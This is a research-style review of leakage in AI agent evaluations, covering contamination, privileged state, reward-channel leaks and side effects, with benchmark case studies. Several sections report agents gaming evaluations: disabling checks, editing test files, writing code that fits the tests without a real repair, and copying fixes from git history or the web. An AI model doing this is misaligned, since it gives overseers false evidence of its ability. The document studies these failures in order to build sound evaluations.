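# Leakage in agent evaluations: its types and how to detect each one

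## What leakage means when the thing tested is an agent

Leakage occurs when information or influence reaches a machine-learning system being tested, or its score, by a path that is not allowed by the claim the test is meant to support. The score can then overstate the system's ability. Researchers have long known this problem from models that make predictions from tables of data. It takes new forms in tests of AI agents, which act over several steps, observing results and choosing what to do next. Some agents learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a numerical reward. Others are language models with tools for running commands, editing files or searching the web.

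### Training data, test data and the classic leak

Developers fit a machine-learning model to a set of examples, the training data. A model can do well on those examples by memorising them, so developers measure it on a second set they have held back, the test data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the convention to two rules: model builders may do anything they like with the training set, and performance on the test set determines the ranking. The ranking means little if the test data, or hints about them, have already reached the model. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this to giving away the answers before an exam.

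*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. The relationship exists in the test data but not in the world the scientific claim is about, so the measured performance is usually too high. From 22 earlier reviews, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields and sorted the errors into eight types. They consider this count a lower bound because most of the reviews checked only the text of papers, not the code. The 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reported 329 papers, and a running list of the same name at Princeton had reached 648 papers in 30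 fields by May 2024.

Their own case study is about predicting civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on the subject with complete code and data. Four contained errors, the same four that claimed complex models performed better. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information about the test data into training. Another had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage vanished in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four papers had appeared in top-ten journals in their fields. According to the Princeton University page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading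 the papers alone.

In the civil-war studies, the researchers introduced the leak before the model made any test predictions. The model received a row of numbers and returned a forecast, and it could not look up whether the war had broken out. This is why a clean split between training and test data prevents so much of the leakage in this kind of science. An agent can look things up during a test, and it can often change them too.

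### The evaluation loop

An agent evaluation is easiest to follow through a small case. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a coding task in which a program lets people log in when they leave the password field empty, and the agent has to repair it. The evaluation goes through six steps:

1. Setup. The harness, which is the software that runs the evaluation from end to end, places a copy of the program in a container (a walled-off space on a computer) and gives the agent a description of the bug.
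2. Observation. The agent reads files, starts the program and looks at the error messages. Everything it can observe or change during the task makes up its environment.
3. Action. The agent edits the code or runs a command, then observes again. A run may need a handful of such rounds or several thousand.
4. Handing in. The agent stops, or runs out of time, and the harness collects the work.
5. Grading. A grader turns the work into a score. Here it is a pair of tests which check that the program now rejects an empty password and a missing one.
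6. Reset. The harness clears the environment for the next attempt or the next task.

The transcript, which some researchers call a trajectory, is the record of what the agent saw, said and did in one run. A reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator goes through much the same loop, except that its grader is a reward function, which may give a score after every action.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking agent evaluations, describes nearly the same sequence and adds a step where the harness releases logs, scores or feedback. The paper stresses that the steps are connected. An early action can alter a file that the grader reads much later, and feedback from one run can shape the next. Checking the grader alone is therefore not enough, because even a correct grader will report a misleading score if the agent has tampered with its input.

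### Passing without solving

Suppose programmers both wrote and fixed the login program after the language model's training ended. The model cannot have memorised the fix, so the evaluation is clean by the standard of the training/test split, but the agent can still pass without working out the repair.

The agent may find the answer stored somewhere. Programmers usually keep their code in git, which records every version of a program, and a careless copy of that record can include the later version in which they fixed the login. The fix may also be on the public web. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an evaluation project covering nine benchmarks, reports that many agents looked up the correct answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such benchmarks, instead of doing the task.

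An agent may influence the grader. If the tests sit in the same container and the harness runs them there, the agent can edit them. It can also leave the tests alone and write code that rejects the two inputs the tests use, without fixing the underlying fault. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found cases of this in its own records. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to repair a bug that made an internal check fail, disabled the check and passed. The same model passed five of 498 tasks with code that fitted the tests but would not have worked as a real repair. Several models also tried to edit the test files, but this did not help them because the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

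An agent may also benefit from an earlier run. If the first agent succeeds at the login task and the reset leaves its changes in the git history, the second agent can copy them, and its score then reflects the first agent's work. Anthropic saw this in some internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous attempts.

A pass mark alone shows none of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent gets the same score whether it repaired a bug by understanding it or by copying a patch from the git history.

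Estimates of how often agents succeed by cheating differ widely. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports CAISI's figures: cheating produced the success in 0.1 to 0.3% of records on two public benchmarks and in 4.8% on an internal one, all lower bounds. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, gives a much larger figure for a newer model. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from retrieving the known fix. When Jain removed the git history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a competing model and promotes its own benchmark, though its own model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so much of the gap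 between CAISI's and Cursor's figures may be due to which models they tested, although the benchmarks and detection tools also differed.

Jain's two figures for Opus 4.8 Max also show why leakage can inflate a score but doesn't always. Retrieved fixes account for roughly 55 of the 87 points, yet closing the routes lowered the score by only 14. On most of the tasks where the model copied an answer, it could apparently have passed without copying.

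### Which kind of leak is it?

The direction of the path is enough to sort these cases.

- Where stored facts reach an agent that is not supposed to read them, the leak is privileged state. Answers, hidden tests and the internal variables of a simulator all belong here.
- Where the path runs into the grader, or back from the grader to the agent, the leak is in the reward channel. The login agent that edits its tests uses the inward path. The return path matters when a harness announces the score after each try, since the agent can then keep guessing until a guess passes.
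- Where a change made by an agent or a grader persists and affects another test case, another run or the outside world, it is an environment side effect.

An incident can involve more than one of these, so the rule applies to each link in the chain. In the leftover git history case, a side effect of the first run put the fix into the repository, and the second agent then read it as privileged state. An auditor should record both because they point to different faults. The reset failed to clear the history, and the agent had access to a history it did not need. Zheng and colleagues also label each link rather than the whole run. Hamin and Edelman use a coarser scheme with two categories. Their "solution contamination" corresponds to privileged state and their "grader gaming" to the inward half of the reward channel, but they have no separate category for leftovers from earlier runs.

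The same rule helps when reading about an evaluation's defences. *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks, lets the agent's container contact only the language model during the work, so the agent can't look up answers on the web. The harness then collects the finished files and grades them outside the container, where the agent can't interfere. The agent sees no scoring guide and receives no score, so it learns nothing from the grader. Whether state survives from one run to the next depends on the reset, not on any of these measures.

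### Contamination, reward hacking and privacy

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in the model's training data. This problem predates agent evaluations, and it is hard to rule out now that developers train models on huge collections of web text. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay notes, evaluators do not know what a model was trained on. Securing the agent's container cannot undo contamination, because it happens before the run begins. CAISI's term "solution contamination" can be confusing because it refers to answers the agent finds during the run. CAISI distinguishes the two, and adds that an agent can find such answers even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

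Reward hacking is behaviour that gets a high score by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the scoring rule is flawed and cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment has gaps, and describes the line between them as fuzzy. A leak, by contrast, is a property of the evaluation, and either can occur without the other. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave a group of recent models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, after blocking the network and removing every later version from the repositories so that no answer could leak. Nearly every model still searched for one, first in the git history and then across the whole file system. This shows that an attempt to find an answer doesn't prove there was a leak. It is weak evidence of how often agents search in ordinary work, because Gui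 picked the tasks for their difficulty and reports that attempts are rare on easy problems.

An agent can also come across the later fix without looking for it, when it runs a routine command to view a project's history. Gui counts such browsing as honest work, which seems fair as a judgement of the agent. But if the agent then uses what it saw, the score is still compromised. NIST's *Background*, a companion page to the CAISI findings, likewise judges validity by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent.

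Privacy leakage, in which an agent reveals someone's confidential information to people who should not have it, is a different subject. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a personnel officer asks an agent to send an update on a job candidate, and the agent passes the candidate's background-check record to the hiring manager. This is a serious failure, but it does not inflate test scores.

### Exposure and use, static and dynamic checks

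Exposure means that a leak path exists, and use means that the agent took it in a particular run. Zheng and colleagues describe a record-matching task whose answers were exposed on the web. One agent worked from the records it was given and another copied the answers, but both received the same reward.

A static check reads the evaluation's code, files and settings without running an agent, so it can find exposure before anyone spends money on a run. A dynamic check runs something and examines what happens, either live or from the records. An auditor needs a dynamic check to establish that a given run used the leak.

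## The eight leakage types of ML-based science, applied to agents

Kapoor and Narayanan divide their eight types of leakage into three groups. L1 covers failures to keep training and test data apart and has four subtypes. L2 covers models that use inputs they should not have. L3 covers test data that differ from the cases the scientific claim is about and has three subtypes. All eight types have counterparts in agent evaluations, though they can be hard to recognise because an agent has no single training set. Developers train a model, then write prompts for it and adjust its scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and calls it at each step. Test tasks can leak into any of these stages.

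### L1.1: No test set

In its original form, this is the textbook error of scoring a model on the data used to train it. Reinforcement-learning researchers did this openly for years. Their standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. They trained an agent on a game and then reported its score on that game.

The Atari games made the problem worse because they are deterministic. Each game starts from the same state, and the same moves always have the same result, so an agent can memorise a sequence and ignore the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated this with the Brute, a crude algorithm that records everything it has tried, repeats the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points,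 while DQN, a well-known deep-learning agent, averaged 3,501. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous move instead of the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. Even without sticky actions, memorising did not work in every game. In Freeway, the Brute scored 1.1 and DQN 32.2.

Sticky actions are now the default. According to Farama's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the Atari software, the developers chose 25% because it was the highest rate at which human players noticed no lag. The version is still worth checking, because Farama lists the repeat probability as 25% in the v5 environments and zero in v4.

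Random repeats stop an agent from replaying a fixed sequence, but the agent is still trained and tested in the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) separated training levels from test levels using CoinRun, a platform game that builds each level from a random number and so has a practically endless supply. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 89% of those levels and 88% of new ones.

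The follow-up was Procgen, a set of 16 games in which agents train on 500 levels and are then tested on the game's full range. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in Atari. The agents learned to complete the first several levels of most games, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

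Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that traditional benchmarks still train and test agents in identical environments. They altered Atari games in ways that should make them no harder for people, for example by stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. Every kind of agent they tried did worse on the altered games overall, and people adapted far better. According to *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), researchers who do test generalisation usually run the agent in many unseen environments and count its successes, which takes a lot of resources.

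Whether same-game testing is leakage depends on what the score is used to claim. A score on the training levels fairly measures how well an agent has mastered those levels, but it is misleading as evidence of skill at new ones. Similarly, a developer who writes and debugs a language-model agent on fifty tasks, then reports its score on those fifty, has no test set, even if the underlying model never trained on any of them.

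### L1.2: Preprocessing on training and test data

Researchers often clean or rebalance their data before training a model. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of oversampling, which adds cases of a rare class. If researchers oversample before splitting the data, material derived from one case can end up in both the training and test sets.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be to rescale an agent's observations with averages that include the test levels. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this in CoinRun by using running averages from training when they tested agents that normalised data inside the network.

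For a language-model agent, the closest thing to preprocessing is writing the prompt. Many prompts contain few-shot examples, which are solved tasks that show the model what to do. If those examples come from the test set, the prompt gives the agent some of the test tasks with their solutions.

This happened in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* on the benchmark tau-bench Airline, where an agent handles a simulated customer's requests to change flight reservations. The paper tested the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official repository. That agent loads its examples from a file, and the file contained tasks from the test set. The leak was found after about $1,000 worth of runs, by searching the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to analyse logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* discarded every result for that agent.

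The team concludes that automated log analysis is essential because the accuracy scores would never have revealed the bug. They are surely right about the scores, but a simple text comparison between the example file and the test tasks would also have found the overlap, with almost no effort and before the first run. The case is worrying because the bug was in the official code. Any group that used the same agent would have had the same leak, so agreement between groups would not have been evidence that their scores were valid.

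### L1.3: Selection on test data

In ML-based science, this type of leakage arises when researchers use the whole dataset, including the test data, to choose a model's inputs. The choice then depends partly on which inputs work well on the test data.

Agent developers have more to choose from, because they can vary the scaffold, the prompt, the random seed and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). If they try several versions and report the best test score, that score will tend to be too high, even if no agent saw an answer.

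Suppose a developer builds ten scaffolds, each of which would solve exactly 50% of tasks in the long run, and tests them all on 100 independent tasks.

1. Luck moves each scaffold's score up or down. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, which is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.
2. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
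3. The best of the ten scaffolds will therefore score about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7% on average.

A developer who reports the winning scaffold's score overstates its ability by almost eight points, because the same scaffold would average 50% on 100 new tasks.

With 50 tasks, the size of tau-bench Airline, the expected best score rises to 60.9%, and with 500 it drops to 53.4%. The bias in this example is larger than in most real cases. Scaffolds that share a model tend to succeed on the same tasks, and if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the bias shrinks from 7.7 points to about 5.4. Real scaffolds also differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine.

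The remedy is to choose on one set of tasks and measure on another. Machado and colleagues apply the same principle to checkpoints. They argue that the best score an agent reached during training is a biased estimate, and that researchers should evaluate that checkpoint again, independently. They prefer to avoid choosing a checkpoint and instead report the average score over the last 100 games of training. This also reveals agents that do well for a while and then collapse, as one of theirs did in the game Centipede.

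The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shows many combinations of model and scaffold, and the team could afford only a single run for most of them. A reader who picks the top row and expects the same score again makes the same mistake as the developer with ten scaffolds.

Selection also favors agents that benefit from measurement errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined the tau-bench Airline results for two other scaffolds, a general-purpose agent and Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark. On tasks that involve the airline's database, the general agent trailed by 13 points. It often ended its conversations in a way that did not start the grader, so only 51% of its attempts were graded, against 98% for Tool-Calling, and the harness recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts, the general agent's accuracy rose from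 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

Most of that gain came from tasks an agent can pass without changing the database. On tasks that require a change, the general agent rose only from 28% to 33%, so the two scaffolds may still differ in ability. But Liu's correction shows that a developer who chose Tool-Calling for its 13-point lead would have been relying largely on a grading fault.

An agent that sees its score after every try can do this kind of selection itself, in which case the leak is in the reward channel.

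### L1.4: Duplicates

If a dataset contains the same case twice, one copy can end up in the training data and the other in the test data. In reinforcement learning, this is easy to prevent when a game can generate enough levels. CoinRun has about four billion possible level numbers, so a test level is unlikely to have appeared in training.

For language models, duplicates mean contamination, which Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, call internal leakage, and it is much harder to prevent.

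Near-copies of test problems in the training data can help a model, just as exact copies can. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

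#### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case for agents is SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench (2023) gave models real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and used the projects' own tests to grade their fixes. Many tasks were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset that human experts had checked. This subset soon became the usual measure of progress in AI coding. Checking the tasks did not address contamination, since the projects and their fixes were already public. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) assessed the benchmark against a checklist and gave it zero on this point because it described no measures to prevent contamination.

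OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Many of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function name that the task never mentions, and others check for features that the task leaves out. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not review.

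The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced details of one task and its fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this.

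The two faults make each other worse. A model will usually fail a test that requires an unstated function name unless it has memorized the fix. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The evidence for this exposure is strong, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points it adds to a score.

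OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), this time mainly because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

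If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, then at least 10% of all tasks are broken ones that the model passes. Some of these passes could come from tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix. Where the tests enforce an unstated requirement, a pass is a reason to investigate how the model met it. Ganhotra notes that the companies still publish their SWE-bench scores but have begun to add footnotes about memorisation.

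### L2: Illegitimate features

A feature is an input a model uses to make its prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. They don't divide this type of leakage further, because only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a feature is legitimate.

For an agent, the counterpart is privileged state, and the inputs are whatever it can reach. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a case from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents build machine-learning models for past data-science competitions. In one gesture-recognition task, the data files given to the agent still contained the correct sequence of gestures. The maintainers knew about this fault and three others but postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating scores already on the leaderboard.

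It can be just as difficult to judge which inputs are legitimate for an agent. In Atari's Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and Blüml and colleagues describe agents that learned to watch the paddle instead of the ball. A human player is allowed to look at the paddle too. It is a fair input for the claim that the agent can beat this opponent, but a poor one for the claim that the agent has learned to track a ball.

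In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) use a wider category, "ground truth access", which covers both answers present in the environment and answers memorised in training. That suits their purpose of spotting suspicious transcripts, but the two problems need different fixes.

### L3.1: Temporal leakage

When a model is meant to predict future events, Kapoor and Narayanan require that its test set contain no data older than the training data. Otherwise, the model could be trained on events that happened after the ones it is tested on.

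The clearest counterpart is the backtest of a forecasting agent. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so researchers ask the agent to pretend the date is, for example, November 2021 and to forecast something whose outcome the researchers already know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways for later knowledge to leak into the backtest.

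The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 test an agent on a question first posed in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions with known outcomes, can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

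#### Search tools that return later pages

Forecasting agents usually have a search tool, which researchers restrict to pages from before the date the agent is supposed to be forecasting from. Search engines enforce this restriction badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter by running searches for 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained important later information, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's results were worse, at 81% and 55%.

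Some pages carried an old date but had changed since, such as a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and that its owners updated through 2023. Other pages had old text but a sidebar with recent headlines. A few revealed the answer by omission, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had a language model forecast 93 of the questions with different sets of pages. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. In this experiment, practically all of the apparent benefit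 of searching therefore came from leaks. The team had found a page with the answer to each of the 93 questions, so the typical effect across all questions would be smaller.

Better filtering helps but may not be enough. For *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark with its own filter, reviewers examined 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 1.37% of them. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that looked at 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Filters also cannot undo the influence of later events on search rankings. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, Google prominently displayed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

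A similar problem affects trading agents that train on historical records. Paleka and colleagues point out that the energy company Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002 and that many databases no longer show the original figures. An agent trained on those databases would trade on numbers that nobody had at the time.

#### Leaks through the model's memory

Even without a search tool, the model's training data may include what happened. Researchers usually rely on the training cutoff, the date when that data is supposed to end. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates as guidance for users but don't guarantee them. The model's release date is a safer limit.

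A common check compares a model's forecasts for events before and after its cutoff, and treats better results before the cutoff as a sign of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this on five leading models. They used only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes, yet four of the five failed the check. A model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time whether or not it has memorised anything. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without outside information, the two effects cannot be separated however many backtest scores are collected.

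They propose two sources of such information. The first is the pattern of errors over time. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff points to memorised outcomes. The second is a comparison with another model that is known to be free of leakage for that period and whose knowledge ages in the same way.

Their mathematics also shows that even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, and because the Brier score squares errors, the new score is (1 − w)² times the honest one. With w = 0.5, the Brier score falls to a quarter of its honest value, so moving the forecast halfway gives three quarters of the improvement that a complete memory would give.

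Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to five models that the common check would have flagged and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. Memorisation may therefore be a smaller problem in forecasting than that check suggests, although their tests could have missed small effects. Their analysis assumes a model without search tools, so it does not cover the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found.

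### L3.2: Nonindependence

Test cases can be new and still be closely related to the training cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images and used different images of the same patients for training and testing. The researchers wanted to make a claim about new patients, but the training data already included images of the test patients.

In coding benchmarks, repositories are the equivalent of patients. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and OpenAI notes that many developers train their models on such projects. A bug reported yesterday in one of them won't duplicate anything in the training data, but the model may know the surrounding code well. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it would handle a company's private code. One solution is to split by repository, so that bugs from the same repository never appear on both sides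 of the split. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), which collects bugs in the software that runs agents, does this in an experiment where a coding agent learns from some of these bugs and then repairs others.

In reinforcement learning, training and test levels are related when they come from the same generator. In Procgen, for example, they share rules, graphics and layout principles. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this kind of overlap when the claim concerns cases that are related in the same way. A Procgen score is therefore good evidence about new levels of the same game, but weak evidence about a game the agent has never played.

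### L3.3: Sampling bias

The last type is a biased choice of test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study on diagnosing autism that left out the borderline cases. Those are often the hardest, so the results probably looked better than they would have in a clinic. The model gets no information it shouldn't have, and earlier writers on leakage did not count this type. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it overstates performance, as the other types do.

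SWE-bench Verified is an example for language-model agents. Experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500, removing those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. This filtering is sensible for fair grading, but OpenAI introduced the benchmark as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve "real-world software issues", and real bug reports are often vague. A high score supports the narrower claim that an agent can solve clearly described problems in a few popular Python projects.

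Forecasting benchmarks also sample events unevenly. Many draw on websites where people compete to predict events, so they favour subjects those people enjoy. Others generate questions from news reports, which cover what happened much more than what did not. On one dataset of this kind, Paleka and colleagues predicted the answers with over 80% accuracy using simple classifiers that picked up on such patterns.

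Reinforcement-learning researchers introduce the same bias when they choose the difficulty of their levels. Procgen has an easy setting for groups with little computing power, but a score on easy levels does not support a claim about hard ones. Limited budgets and restricted access can also bias results on language-model benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and for two other benchmarks it used the public tasks instead of the private ones behind the official rankings. The paper acknowledges that the mix of private tasks may differ.

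### The catalogue and its gap

| Type | In ML-based science | For reinforcement-learning agents | For language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | Scoring a model on its training data | Scoring on the levels or games used in training | Reporting a score on the tasks used to build and debug the agent |
| L1.2 Preprocessing on all data | Rebalancing data before the split | Scaling observations with averages that include test levels | Few-shot examples or prompts made from test tasks |
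| L1.3 Selection on test data | Choosing inputs with the help of test data | Reporting the best checkpoint or seed | Reporting the best of several scaffolds or prompts |
| L1.4 Duplicates | The same case in training and test data | The same level in training and test sets | Test tasks, fixes or near-copies in the model's training data |
| L2 Illegitimate features | An input that stands in for the outcome | Simulator variables the agent should not see | Answers or hidden tests within the agent's reach |
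| L3.1 Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period | Historical simulators that contain later revisions | Backtests with later web pages or memorised outcomes |
| L3.2 Nonindependence | The same patient in training and test data | Levels from one generator, with a claim about other games | Tasks from repositories the model trained on |
| L3.3 Sampling bias | Leaving out borderline cases | Testing on easy levels only | Filtering out vague tasks, or using only the public ones |

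In every row, either information flows towards the model or a person has chosen the wrong test, because the catalogue assumes a model that cannot act. A model that predicts high blood pressure cannot change the patient's diagnosis to match its prediction or leave a note for the next model. An agent can do the equivalent of both by editing the tests that grade its work and changing files that a later run will use. None of the eight types covers what an agent writes, although L2 covers what it reads.

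The catalogue also assumes that researchers introduce the leakage. Mohl and colleagues mention PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent's task is to improve a language model by further training. A language model that reviewed the agents' code and data flagged 23 cases of misused test data across five agents. This misuse belongs to group L1, but the agent under evaluation committed it, so inspecting the benchmark's data before the run could not have found it.

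## Deciding what the agent may see and change

An audit starts from the claim that the score is meant to support, because that claim determines which paths count as leaks. For the login task, the claim might be that an agent can repair a fault in an unfamiliar program without having seen the repair. In that case, an agent that copies the fix from the web gets a misleading score. But if the claim is only that the agent can get a broken program working again using everything a programmer has at hand, the same web search is ordinary work, even though the container, the commands and the score are identical.

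### The permission list

Once auditors have written down the claim, they can list every resource in the evaluation, with who may read it, who may write it and when. Under the stricter claim, the list for the login task would look roughly like this:

| Resource | Who may read it | Who may write it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the bug | Agent | Benchmark authors | From setup onwards |
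| The program's code | Agent, grader | Agent | The agent until it hands in, the grader afterwards |
| History up to the bug | Agent | Nobody | During the agent's work |
| Later versions with the fix | Benchmark authors | Nobody | Never during a run |
| The two password tests | Grader | Benchmark authors | Only during grading |
| Score and test output | Evaluator | Grader | After the run, and never to a later agent |
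| The web | Nobody | Nobody | Never during a run |

Under the looser claim, the last row would change, and so would the row for later versions.

The timing column is easy to neglect. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) build timing into SplitBench, their system for grading coding agents, by sorting every resource into three classes. The agent can see public materials while it works. Evaluation inputs appear only in a separate environment, where the harness runs the agent's finished code. Hidden materials, such as expected answers, never leave the trusted grader. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" yields "ace". The finished code must receive "abcdef" to be tested, while "ace" stays in the grader. The agent has stopped work by then, so it cannot adapt its code to the input.

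Listing facts is safer than listing files, because one fact can be in several places. The login fix might be in the git history, on the web and in a newer release of the program. Houlamy and colleagues mention agents that obtained a fix by installing a newer release, which an auditor who had only cleaned the git history would have missed.

### Why software cannot write the list alone

Software can find most of the resources by reading the container's files, settings and network rules, but it cannot determine which of them the agent should have. For illegitimate features (L2), Kapoor and Narayanan therefore offer no subtypes and advise researchers to specify which inputs are suitable and justify the choice from knowledge of the field. In their blood-pressure example, the record of a patient's drugs is illegitimate because the model would not have it when assessing a new patient. A program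 that scanned the data could not distinguish this record from a good input, because both predict the outcome well.

Mohl and colleagues ran into this limit when they had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review transcripts from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack software with publicly known security flaws. In one task the target was D-Tale, a program for viewing data tables. D-Tale contained a fixed default key for signing the cookies that identify logged-in users. Without looking for the key, the agent remarked that the key was known, used it to forge a cookie and passed the task.

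Both models and a human reviewer gave this run a 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, meaning possible but inconclusive evidence of a violation. According to one model's review, the key appeared in neither the task description nor any tool output, so the agent had apparently remembered it from training. It was fairly clear what had happened, but not whether the benchmark allowed it.

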